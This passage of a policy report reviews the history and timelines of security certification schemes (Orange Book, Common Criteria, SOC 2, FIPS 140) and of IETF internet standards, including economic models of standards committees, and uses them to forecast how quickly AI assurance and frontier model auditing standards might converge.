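Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product. Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, seven years after a government policy directed agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. By then an agency could hardly buy a commercial operating system that had not passed at C2. The Orange Book therefore reached majority use in its intended market after roughly 12 years, with considerable help from the government as buyer.

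Agreeing on what the text meant was harder, even though a single agency ran every evaluation. The 1982 draft gave examples of real systems for each class, but the published version left them out. One was RACF, an IBM security product listed as a candidate for C2, which the evaluators put in C1 in 1984. Discussion at the time centred on its lack of a control to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. A competing product had the control and passed at C2. Manufacturers and evaluators later argued about whether a channel between two running programs counted as a "named object", and how far the rules applied to staff in the machine room. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and knew what the text meant, but the evaluators who had to apply it often did not.

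#### Why the national schemes merged

The American scheme was open only to American manufacturers, so other governments set up their own. In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined their criteria into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) compared with the Orange Book. ITSEC graded a product's security functions separately from the evaluators' confidence in them, whereas each Orange Book class bundled the two. A manufacturer that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe had to have the same product evaluated twice.

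That duplication was the main pressure for a merger, and the timing was convenient because the Americans were already rewriting their criteria. They distributed several thousand copies of a draft replacement, the Federal Criteria. Between January and April 1993, about 120 organisations from North America and Europe sent in over 20,000 comments, according to the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings*. At that workshop in June, NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that they would instead write a Common Criteria with the Canadians and Europeans.

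Version 1 of the Common Criteria appeared in January 1996. In October 1998 (1999 according to Lipner), the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom signed an arrangement to accept one another's certificates. ISO and IEC published the text as ISO/IEC 15408 in December 1999. The scheme reached a shared text 16.4 years after the 1982 draft, but only about eight years after ITSEC gave the Orange Book a serious rival. The eight-year figure is the better guide for organisational AI assurance, where rival schemes already exist. It may still be optimistic, because a handful of governments owned all the competing security texts and did not depend on certificates for income, whereas some owners of AI schemes do.

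#### Why governments cut recognition back

The 1998 arrangement covered the lowest four of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, which set how closely a laboratory examines a product and how much design documentation the manufacturer has to supply. In July 2014 the members replaced it with a narrower one. They now recognise evaluations against protection profiles they have written together, each a list of requirements and tests for one kind of product, such as firewalls. They recognise other evaluations only up to level 2.

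Lipner's explanation is that the evaluations had not made products more secure. In the late 1990s researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and products that had passed an evaluation fared no better than those that had not. By 2005 some national schemes were questioning the process. The members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations, with their design documents, brought no benefit. In March 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, was not worth its cost.

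Incentives probably also played a part. The NSA evaluated products itself under the Orange Book, but under the Common Criteria the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. Murdoch, in *How Certification Systems Fail*, partly blames this conflict of interest for flaws in certified payment equipment. A government that accepts foreign certificates relies on laboratories it does not supervise, whose clients want to pass. Prescribing the tests limits how lenient those laboratories can be. The American scheme now requires "exact conformance", meaning that laboratories evaluate every product in a category against the same profile, with nothing added or left out.

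A field can therefore lose a milestone it has reached. The Common Criteria had broad mutual recognition for nearly sixteen years, then gave up much of it to make the remaining certificates easier to compare. Membership has kept growing, and Jonathan Rolf, a former director of the American scheme, told Daly (2026) that 36 countries now belong to the arrangement. He said the arrangement's future was his biggest challenge in the job, because the European Union has introduced its own Common Criteria scheme and the members have not yet settled how the two fit together.

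#### How long a certificate stayed current

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of failed and troubled evaluations, describes the choice an operator faces when the manufacturer issues a security patch. The operator can install the patch and leave the certified version behind, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers know about. A certificate that may have taken years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars can therefore be out of date on the day of the first patch.

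The certified configuration can be just as restrictive. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, recalled that Microsoft's Windows NT earned its C2 rating only for a machine with no network connection and no removable disks. Few customers ran it that way. Patel reports that manufacturers still tend to put the instructions for the certified configuration in a separate supplement that administrators may never find.

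Members of the scheme can extend a certificate to cover minor changes, but the process is slow. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes an update, issued three years after certification, that fixed three flaws already public before the original certificate was issued. Rolf pointed to mobile phones, where a new product comes out about every six months and keeping certificates current can cost a manufacturer hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, perhaps more than a million.

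#### Whether certified products were safer

Janovsky and colleagues have the best evidence on this. They automatically matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, active and archived, with the US government's database of known software vulnerabilities. When they checked a sample by hand, 89 per cent of the matches were right. They found at least one vulnerability in 362 certified products, which probably understates the total. About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, and the rest before it.

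They then asked whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise together. Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02). Products with higher levels tended to have vulnerabilities of lower average severity, but the correlation was modest (−0.28).

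Even the modest link is uncertain, because products evaluated at high levels may be simpler or attract less attention from researchers. The study left out smart cards, whose makers rarely report to the database, and had no comparison group of uncertified products. The most common kinds of flaw were much the same as in open-source software, which gives no evidence that certification had removed any particular type. However, Rolf said that in many cases under the American scheme, testing had found problems and manufacturers had removed them.

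Certificates were also a poor way to trace which products shared a flaw. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a widely used Infineon library that let attackers work out private keys. It affected chips certified at high levels. An Austrian company had circulated an incident report through the EU in June, but the Estonian government learned only in September, shortly before elections with online voting, that its national identity cards had the flaw. When Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from the certificates named in the report, they found more than a hundred related certificates. Estonia's, which covered a different chip that used the same library, was not among them.

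### Audits of service companies

Accountants became involved in security through their audits of financial statements. A company that outsources its payroll still needs its own auditor to trust the payroll figures. Without some shared arrangement, every client's auditor would have to visit the payroll firm. In April 1992 the AICPA published Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which let a single auditor examine the payroll firm and send a report to all the clients' auditors.

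SAS 70 had no list of required controls. The service company described its own controls and objectives, and the auditor reported on those, so two companies could get clean reports after very different examinations. Data centres and software firms advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certificate existed. SAS 70 meets the lenient version of the test for a first text but not the strict one, because an outsider could not have found that a company lacked something the standard required.

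In 1999 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published SysTrust, a set of fixed criteria for reliable systems. In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with two kinds of report. SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect clients' financial reporting, while SOC 2 reports assess security and related matters against criteria descended from the 1999 set. It had taken 19 years from the introduction of SAS 70 to attach fixed security criteria to a report that buyers were already requesting. Companies still choose which controls to use to satisfy each criterion.

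The AICPA last rewrote the criteria in 2017 and added guidance in 2022. The draft it opened for comment in October 2026 would merge overlapping criteria and drop some that are no longer needed. It would also add "points of focus", which guide auditors without binding them, on AI governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts, poisoned data and the disclosure of AI-generated output. Umesh reports that comments close on 15 January 2027 and that the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed. The two full revisions would be about ten years apart, so an AI safety problem found just after the draft appeared could wait a long time to be added to the criteria.

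Unlike a product certificate, a SOC 2 report remains valid after a new software release, because the auditor examined how the company works rather than one version of a product. The more thorough kind, called Type 2, covers a past period of several months to a year and gives no assurance about anything after that period ends. For the time since then, customers commonly accept a "bridge letter" in which the company itself states that nothing important has changed.

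It is hard for outsiders to tell whether audited companies suffer fewer breaches, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and there is no public register of them. Researchers therefore cannot match audits with breaches as Janovsky and colleagues matched certificates with vulnerabilities. Without a register, it is also impossible to tell whether most of the firms SOC 2 is meant for use it. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 still have no shared text, more than 34 years after SAS 70.

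### Testing of cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is a chip or software library that encrypts data and protects the keys. In January 1994 NIST published requirements for such modules as FIPS 140-1, a Federal Information Processing Standard. An earlier version covered only equipment built around a single cipher. In July 1995 NIST and Canada's signals intelligence agency started a joint programme in which accredited laboratories test modules and the two governments review the test reports.

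The programme had a usable standard from the start and one shared by two countries after a year and a half, but keeping it current was much harder. FIPS 140-2 followed in May 2001, 7.4 years after its predecessor, and FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, after another 17.8 years. NIST announced the second revision in 2005 and issued drafts in 2007 and 2009, but eventually dropped its own text and adopted ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard derived from FIPS 140-2. The American requirements took 25.2 years from 1994 to merge with an international text.

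By February 2024, nearly five years after FIPS 140-3 was published, only 19 modules had completed validation under it, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST responded by offering provisional validation to modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024. FIPS 140-2 certificates remained active until September 2026, seven and a half years after FIPS 140-3 came out.

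The delay came largely from a shortage of reviewers. In slides from October 2025, Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. He counted 236 modules in process that September and seven validations across August and September. He added that the provisional certificates had done little to shorten the wait. A year later the list still had 198 modules, according to sec-certs' *Modules In Process*, a daily record of NIST's figures.

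Two modules spent most of their recorded time on the FIPS 140 Modules in Process (MIP) list waiting for review to begin. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module records at least 341 days on the list, 250 of them before the review began. For an Amazon module, sec-certs records at least 377 days, 329 of them before the review. These figures exclude laboratory work. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a security vendor, puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months.

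The backlog has been shrinking, according to *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026), an announcement from another vendor. But the backlog predates FIPS 140-3. SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue* describes a ten-month queue in 2013, up from seven and a half months in May of that year. Even when a standard has an agreed text, accredited laboratories and a captive market, companies can still face long waits because too few people check the reports.

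Validation applies to a specific version of a module on the platforms where the laboratory tested it. Patel notes that a certificate may not cover the product a customer buys, because it may leave out the encryption mode in use, come from tests on a different processor, or predate the latest patch. With waits like Amazon's, a module that needs a fix while in the queue can end up with a certificate for a version its maker has already replaced.

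This programme has the strongest claim to accuracy of the three. A laboratory can give an encryption algorithm a known input and compare the output with the right answer, and two laboratories that run the test properly will agree. Other requirements are harder to verify. The strength of a key depends on how unpredictable the random numbers behind it are, and Patel describes devices that could not store enough raw data for the laboratory to measure this. Janovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers found critically flawed random number settings in modules the scheme had approved, simply by reading the documents it had published about them.

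### Stewart Baker's argument

In 2024 Microsoft asked experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear energy, what their experience of testing could teach AI. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the cybersecurity study. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, he recalls that many experts were sure the way to secure shared computers was to set standards and test systems against them. Sixty years later, he thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a partial success". He attributes the failures partly to politics and policy, and expects those failures to show how AI safety standards will succeed and fail.

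In Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), Baker described early design choices as carrying the "DNA" of their historical moment, and the experts agreed that such choices are hard to undo.

All three histories fit the description "partial success", though in different ways. Product evaluation achieved a shared text and international recognition, but evaluated products held up no better under attack. Cryptographic testing measures part of its subject well but takes far too long. SOC 2 has become routine for American software buyers, but there is no public evidence on whether it reduces breaches.

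Some early choices did disappear. By about 1990, manufacturers were no longer starting work on systems in the higher Orange Book classes, and the AICPA later dropped the open-ended format of SAS 70. But the practice of certifying one frozen version lasted. It made sense for a mainframe that changed rarely and stood in a guarded room. Rolf described how his staff struggled to apply it to cloud services, which have no single version to test, and said that work on certifying AI was only beginning. If an AI assurance scheme starts by certifying a named model version, this history suggests that its owners will find the practice hard to abandon, even though Brundage and colleagues expect findings about frontier models to become misleading within days or weeks.

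Politics explains much of the timing. Governments created the rival schemes by shutting out foreign manufacturers, merged them to end double evaluation, and narrowed recognition when they lost confidence in the results. Politics explains the weak security less well. In *NISTs Software UnStandards*, Choi (2025) studied the separate federal software standards that NIST tried to establish in the 1970s and 1980s. He attributes their failure to basic difficulties in software development that persist today, and argues that this experience is why NIST's recent risk frameworks avoid concrete metrics and rely on volunteers. Patel's account of the laboratory supports Choi. An evaluator can follow a script to check that a login screen rejects a wrong password, but not to find a flaw that nobody has thought of. How thoroughly the evaluator searches for such flaws depends on skill and remaining time.

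Software companies have also come to rely heavily on outside researchers who look for flaws after release and report them privately, sometimes for a reward. This continuous search suits software because software keeps changing. In Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the company's Amanda Craig Deckard suggests that the practice may have grown because software was tested less before release than medicines are. Microsoft sells software and has an interest in light rules before release, but the explanation fits the record.

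A scheme can converge without measuring security well, which is the most important result for a forecast. Judged by its agreed text and growing list of member countries, the Common Criteria was a success around 2000, at about the time researchers were breaking into evaluated products. Progress on the first three milestones is weak evidence for the fourth, consistent results, so a forecast has to estimate the fourth separately. Consistent results can also be inaccurate, because two laboratories can run the same narrow test, agree completely and both miss the flaw.

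### Years to each milestone

The table gives years from the start of each clock. A case also counts as unfinished if there is no good evidence that the scheme has reached the milestone. For products and modules, majority use is measured across products on the market, not organisations.

| Milestone | Secure products | Service company audits | Cryptographic modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | May 1982, public draft of the Orange Book | April 1992, SAS 70 | January 1994, FIPS 140-1 |
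| First text | 1.3 | 0 on a lenient reading; about 7 with fixed criteria | 0 |
| Shared text | 16.4, cut back in 2014 | Unfinished at 34.7 | 1.5 for the US and Canada; 25.2 for an international text |
| Majority use | About 12 in US government purchasing; unfinished at 44.6 elsewhere | Unfinished at 34.7; no public count | Unfinished at 32.9; no public count |
| Consistent results | Unfinished at 44.6 | Unfinished at 34.7 | Reached for algorithm tests; unfinished at 32.9 for whole modules |

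## How long internet standards took to agree and to spread

Researchers can time internet standards more precisely than security schemes because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) works in public. The IETF, founded in 1986, is an open body of engineers that maintains the protocols the internet runs on. Its archives hold dated drafts and more than two million emails, so researchers can measure how long agreement took and test what slowed it.

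### How a draft becomes a standard

The IETF publishes its finished documents as numbered Requests for Comments (RFCs). Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out the current rules in a draft that consolidates older ones. A document usually goes through six stages:

1. Someone posts an Internet-Draft to a public repository. Anyone can do this, and the draft expires after six months unless its authors update it.
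2. A working group, which anyone can join, adopts the draft and takes control of its content.
3. The group revises the draft until its chair judges that there is "rough consensus", then makes a last call for objections.
4. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a board of about twenty experienced participants, invites comments from the whole IETF for at least two weeks.
5. The IESG approves the draft or sends it back to the working group.
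6. Editors prepare the text and the authors approve their changes. The IETF calls this last check AUTH48, because it is supposed to take 48 hours.

Rough consensus is a judgement based on the arguments, not the number of supporters. According to IETF training slides for newcomers, a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against might be.

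The rules require a draft to be public for two weeks before the group can ask for approval, and the last call adds two more weeks. In theory, a group could finish in little over a month.

A new protocol enters the standards track as a Proposed Standard, which usually requires no working implementation. To reach the higher level, Internet Standard, it needs wide deployment and at least two independent implementations that work together. The IETF also publishes Informational and Experimental RFCs, which go through the same review but are not standards.

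### Three measurements of the time to publication

Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, picked 20 of that year's RFCs at random, reconstructed the dates of each stage and asked the authors what had caused the delays. Three of the 20 had bypassed the working groups. The other 17 took 3 years and 4 months on average, including 2 years and 10 months in the working group. IETF-wide review took three to four months, and so did editing and publication. AUTH48, the authors' final check before publication, lasted 39 days on average. Authors blamed time zones, disputes over edits and their other priorities.

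One of the 20 was an instruction to software makers to stop using two obsolete encryption methods in a common login system, and it took a year and a half. For most of the 280 days between last call and approval, the IESG had not settled a question about an older document's status, and nobody was pushing for an answer.

Huitema also sampled 20 RFCs from 1998 and 20 from 2008. The median time was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018. He warned that the samples were too small for general statistics, but a much larger study found a similar rise. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) used the IETF's database to time 5,707 RFCs published from 2001 to 2020. The median rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Their introduction calls these figures averages, but the analysis shows they are medians.

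Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, gives a far longer time of six to eight years, about four times as long as twenty years earlier. Geoff Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. His slides do not explain the calculation, and the relevant charts are labelled "Missing data".

Dividing six to eight years by four gives one and a half to two years for the early 2000s, close to McQuistin and colleagues' 1.3 years for 2001. So the disagreement is about recent documents, for which Huston's figure is about double theirs. Huston's own figures make it unlikely that RFCs slowed down sharply between 2020 and 2024. In August 2020 the average draft in the repository was 2 years and 17 days old, according to his APNIC article *The making of an RFC in today's IETF* (2020). By February 2024 the average was 825 days, only a tenth higher.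 If the time to publication had doubled, the repository should have filled up with older drafts. This check is rough, because most drafts never become RFCs.

Different starting points could explain part of the gap. Huitema measured from the first draft linked to each RFC. The encryption document had replaced a similar draft that stalled in another working group, so its year and a half doesn't include that earlier work. Tracing ideas back through abandoned drafts would give longer times. For a forecast, a little over three years is the best-supported figure for a single document, and six to eight years is plausible only for ideas that had to start again.

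These times, including the three-year median, suffer from survivorship bias because they cover only the drafts that became RFCs. Huston counted 39,719 drafts since June 1989 and 8,225 RFCs over the same period, a success rate of 21 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because a draft often gets a new name when a working group adopts it and the count may include both.

The measurements do not establish what caused the slowdown. McQuistin and colleagues found that RFCs had not become longer. Newer ones contain more formal requirements and refer to more earlier documents, but neither was strongly correlated with the time to publication, whereas the number of drafts was. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 others in a year also rose, from 5.5 per cent in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015.

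Huston blames a change in what RFCs are for. Early RFCs described software that already ran, and engineers could correct them later. Once the IETF became the established authority, people treated its documents as instructions to obey, and reviewers began to worry about every word. His own 28-page draft went through 22 revisions in 29 months, and he still found errors in text that had passed review.

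### Simcoe's test of commercial conflict

A third explanation for the slowdown is commercial interests. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked how much of the slowdown this change caused.

He models a committee in which each member backs its own design. In every round, the members spend resources to take part, and their designs may improve. The member with the best design proposes it and may offer the others concessions, such as a cheap patent licence. If everyone accepts, the committee adopts the design. Otherwise, it starts another round.

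Let *x* be the quality of the proposed design, π(*x*,1) its value to the winner and π(*x*,0) its value to each of the *k* losers. The winner gives each loser a concession that costs *b*, which the loser values at only γ*b*, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Another round of talks is worth *W* to each member. The losers accept if

π(*x*,0) + γ*b* ≥ *W*

and the winner is willing to make the offer if

π(*x*,1) − *kb* ≥ *W*.

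An example with invented figures has two members, each of whom values waiting at 10. Agreeing on the design is worth 14 to the winner and 7 to the loser, so together they would get 21 by agreeing and 20 by waiting. If concessions keep their full value (γ = 1), the winner can give up 3 to bring the loser to 10 and still have 11, so they agree. If concessions lose half their value (γ = 0.5), the winner has to give up 6 to bring the loser to 10. That leaves the winner with 8, which is less than waiting is worth, so the talks go on even though the pair would get more in total by agreeing without a concession.

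Some delay is useful in this model, because designs improve while the members talk. Delay becomes wasteful when members gain privately from winning and lose by conceding. Simcoe therefore expected committees to take longer as the commercial stakes rose, and longer still when members could not easily compensate one another.

#### The comparison with non-standards

A slow document might be contested or just difficult. To tell the two apart, Simcoe compared standards with Informational and Experimental RFCs, which often come from the same working groups and go through the same review. Companies have little reason to fight over them, because nobody has to build products to match. He estimated

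*T* = α*S* + β*C* + τ(*S* × *C*) + controls,

where *T* is the number of days from first to final draft, *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 otherwise, and *C* is the working group's commercial share. The coefficient τ is how many more days each percentage point of commercial share adds for standards than for non-standards. Simcoe measured the share as the percentage of email domains on the group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations, and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

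His data covered 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Standards took 774 days on average and non-standards 595. The main regression used 773 standards and 393 non-standards and gave an estimate of 7.8 days for τ. The commercial share rose by about 30 percentage points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra delay for a typical standard. Other versions of the test gave estimates between about 50% and 150% of that size.

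| Version of the test | Days per percentage point (standard error) | Delay implied by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.8 (1.9) | about 8 months |
| Standards matched to similar non-standards | 6.8 (1.9) | about 7 months |
| Comparison within the same working group | 5.4 (2.1) | about 5 months |
| Adjusted for documents that changed track | 12.3 (5.9) | about 12 months |
| Standards only, no comparison group | 4.2 (1.5) | about 4 months |

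The pattern across subjects supports Simcoe's explanation. The effect was largest, at up to 11.7 days per point, for protocols close to applications, where companies were competing to launch new products. It was around zero in some other areas. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, relative to non-standards, than those with only commercial authors. This gap fell to three months and was no longer statistically significant when Simcoe compared documents within the same group. He suggests that academic and non-profit authors have less to trade, since a company can give way on one standard in return for support on another.

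#### What weakens the inference

The 7.8 days are the difference between two trends. For each percentage point rise in the commercial share, standards took about 4.5 days longer and non-standards took 3.3 days less. The conflict accounts for all 7.8 days only if standards would otherwise have sped up as much as non-standards did.

A document's authors and the IESG choose its track, so standards and non-standards are not random samples. A proposal that meets fierce opposition can end up as an Informational RFC, as one did after 48 revisions on the standards track. Such cases make non-standards look slower and hide part of the effect. Simcoe tried to correct for this by measuring how often a first draft used formal words such as MUST and SHALL, a sign that its authors had intended a standard from the start. This gave the estimate of 12.3 days, which has a wide margin of error.

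The commercial share may also reflect technical difficulty, since groups with many companies may have worked on protocols that were harder to specify exactly. An Informational document on the same subject would avoid that difficulty. Non-standards also slowed down, by 31 days a year against 49 for standards, so about two-thirds of the slowdown happened even where companies had little to fight over.

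McQuistin and colleagues offer a partial check on the following two decades, although they did not repeat Simcoe's comparison. Between 2001 and 2020 the academic share of authors rose from 8.1 to 13.6 per cent while the median time more than doubled, so growing commercial participation is a poor explanation for the later slowdown. On this evidence, commercial conflict adds months to a document, and other causes add more.

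### From publication to use

Publication does not oblige anyone to use a protocol. Two of the IETF's most important standards had very different histories after it.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Work on version 1.3 was slow, taking 4.3 years by Huitema's dates, from the first draft in April 2014 to publication in August 2018. The working group stage took 1,400 days. During the 4.3 years, participants built and tested several implementations, and researchers checked the design mathematically. Trials on real networks revealed problems when the text was almost ready.

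TLS 1.3 spread quickly. By around 2021 it was the preferred version on most of the top million web servers, according to a survey by the security company F5 reported in TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols*. SSL Insights, citing the monitoring service Qualys SSL Pulse, reports that 75.3 per cent of leading sites and roughly 90 per cent of browsers supported it in June 2025. A later F5 survey found that a quarter of the top million sites did not support it.

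Every site in the Qualys sample still supported TLS 1.2. Pressure to drop it is growing because only TLS 1.3 offers key exchange meant to withstand quantum computers. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, a survey of 819,002 sites, Helme (2026) says this kind of key exchange has arrived at scale. How's My SSL?, a service that grades the security of users' software, will rate TLS 1.2 connections "Bad" from 14 December 2026 (*TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes*, 2026).

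IPv6 is the replacement for IPv4, the addressing system that allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. The IETF published the first IPv6 specification in December 1995. Google has measured the share of its users who connect over IPv6 since 2008. *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone* (Ford, 2022) reports that this share passed 40 per cent in April 2022, up from 35 per cent a year earlier. It first exceeded half, at 50.10 per cent, on 28 March 2026 (Ford, 2026), more than thirty years after the first specification.

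Other measures are lower. ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* (2026) lists 40.1 per cent from the network company Cloudflare and 43.13 per cent from APNIC. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) adds that a single worldwide figure hides very uneven uptake. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush objected that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube. He noted that IPv6 carries only about 10 per cent of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand traffic to one another.

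| | TLS 1.3 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2018 | December 1995 |
| Majority use | Around 2021, among leading websites | March 2026, among Google's users; not reached on other measures |
| Years from publication to majority use | About 3 | 30.3 on Google's measure; unfinished at 31.0 on others |
| Predecessor in late 2026 | Still widely supported | Still in general use |

#### Who pays and who gains

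A website operator who turns on TLS 1.3 immediately gets faster and safer connections with every visitor whose browser supports it. Other visitors lose nothing, because their connections fall back to TLS 1.2. The change takes little work, and many operators receive the new version in a routine software update or from their hosting company.

A network operator who adopts IPv6 has to run and secure it alongside IPv4, because a machine with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Customers see little difference. ThreatCluster's summary attributes the slow uptake to this lack of attractive features and to network address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address. Established networks could therefore put off the change cheaply. The largest gains go to networks that are short of addresses, and to everyone once the world can switch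 IPv4 off, but no single operator can make that happen.

Products kept connecting without IPv6, which complicates using internet protocols as the fast end of the forecast range. In time to majority use, IPv6 belongs with ISO/IEC 27001, and only TLS 1.3 marks the fast end. TLS 1.3 also had an advantage that a new assurance scheme lacks, because it upgraded a protocol that nearly every website already used.

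A method can also spread before a standards body agrees on it. CUBIC, which computers use to adjust their sending speed to avoid congestion, dates from 2005. Linux adopted it soon afterwards, and other major operating systems followed. The IETF did not publish it as an RFC until 2018. The people who wrote the RFC told Huitema that they had given it low priority because CUBIC was already in use.

### Lessons for assurance standards

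The IETF's timings show how long standards usually take in a body that already has rules, members and a settled claim to the subject. Frontier model auditing has none of these for a common standard. In Huitema's sample, an eight-page extension to TLS took more than three years. Its authors said the biggest setbacks came at the start, when two working groups considered it and the IETF then had to create a new one. Some of the companies that had planned to implement it lost interest in the meantime. A little over three years is therefore closer to a minimum than a midpoint for a contested frontier auditing standard that still needs a body to develop it.

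Simcoe suggests that his argument also applies to certification programmes and codes of conduct, though conflict there may take forms other than delay, such as competing standards or a search for the friendliest standards body. This fits AI assurance well. When the IETF chooses a protocol, a company that backed another design has to rebuild its product or lose the ability to connect, so it has good reason to stay and argue. The owner of a losing assurance scheme can keep selling it, so committees on AI assurance may finish their texts faster than Simcoe's results imply, while the field takes longer to agree on a shared standard. Separate organisations produced ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, and neither had to wait for the other's agreement.

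Simcoe's finding that committees agree sooner before commercial pressure arrives also suggests slow agreement on frontier auditing, because frontier developers are already under a great deal of that pressure. A threshold that could delay a model's release matters more to a developer than most protocol choices did to a software company in the 1990s. The range of 4 to 12 months is therefore a modest allowance for conflict over a standard with such a threshold, and the true figure could be well above it. Government institutes and non-profits may also find it hard to offer developers anything in exchange, as academic authors in Simcoe's study apparently did.

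The IETF can test whether a text is clear enough with little work, by having two teams build the protocol separately and checking whether their programs can communicate. If they can't, the teams have read the text differently or made a mistake, and they can usually find out which within days. The equivalent for assurance, the two-assessor test of consistent results, takes far more work and leaves room to argue over who was right. The history of CUBIC suggests that assurance standards could get some of the same benefit by writing down practices that several organisations already use. The frontier safety policies could serve this purpose where they overlap, as in their deployment safeguards, but they share no common practice on thresholds.

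Who pays and who benefits matters as much for assurance as for protocols. A certificate is useful to its holder as soon as one customer accepts it, even if no other company has one, and in that respect it resembles TLS 1.3. If nobody asks for the certificate, the company pays and outsiders get most of the benefit, which is closer to the position of an operator considering IPv6. Business customers create some demand for organisational assurance, but frontier auditing mainly benefits members of the public, who do not sign contracts with the developer and so cannot make an audit a condition of sale.

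Old schemes are also likely to remain in use after new ones appear. Websites keep TLS 1.2 for visitors who have not upgraded, and networks run IPv4 alongside IPv6. Similarly, a supplier that pays for both a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can drop one only when the last important customer stops asking for it. If AI schemes follow this pattern, a new common standard would at first add an audit for many companies, and the savings that are supposed to encourage adoption would come late.

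## Whether a few dominant companies speed agreement

Frontier AI involves far fewer parties than the internet did, and a small group should find it easier to reach agreement. In Simcoe's committee model, the winner compensates every loser. If winning is worth 8 units more to a company than further talks, and it must give up 1 unit to compensate each rival, it can get five rivals to agree but not eleven.

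The counterargument is that large companies in a small group each have a lot at stake, so each has the means and the reason to hold out. Simcoe's finding that IETF standards took longer as commercial participation grew is consistent with this.

### Committees and markets

Companies can negotiate a common standard in a committee before anyone commits to a design. They can also leave it to the market, where a company commits to its own design without consulting anyone and agreement depends on the others following. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, found that the committee was slower than the market but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed.

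*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of the economics of standards, models two companies that prefer different designs. If they adopt different designs, each gets *B*. If they adopt the same design, each gets *C*, which is larger than *B*, and the company that prefers that design gets an extra *D*.

In an example with *B* = 2, *C* = 6 and *D* = 4, each round of delay reduces every payoff by a tenth. In the market version, each company either commits to its own design or waits. If both commit in the same round, they are permanently left with two designs. Neither company can safely commit every time, so each commits at random, with a 56 per cent probability per round, which makes its rival indifferent between committing and waiting. The companies get a common standard 62 per cent of the time, after 1.2 rounds on average, and each has an expected payoff of 5.6.

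In the committee version, each company either insists on its design or concedes in each round, and a coin toss settles it if both concede. Each has about a 14 per cent chance of conceding per round. They always agree eventually, after 3.7 rounds on average. Each company's expected payoff is 6.3, which is higher than under the faster method.

The figures change sharply when separate standards are nearly as good as a common one. With *B* = 5 instead of 2, companies in the market version commit 82 per cent of the time and reach a common standard only 30 per cent of the time. AI assurance is closer to this case, because an AI product works whichever scheme its maker follows.

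Farrell and Saloner also studied a hybrid system, in which companies negotiate but any of them may commit in the meantime, and found that it worked better than a committee alone. A frontier developer could make a similar commitment by accepting an outside audit against published criteria while talks continued. Its rivals would then have to follow or explain why they had not.

### Holding out

The committee game leaves out the quality of the designs. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, add it by treating the committee as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Two companies each make a proposal, and each knows the quality *q* of its own proposal but not its rival's. They cannot compromise or pay each other. When one concedes, the winner gets *W* times the quality of the winning proposal and the loser gets *L* times that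 quality. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as

*v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*,

so *v* = 0.5 means that the winner gets 50 per cent more than the loser.

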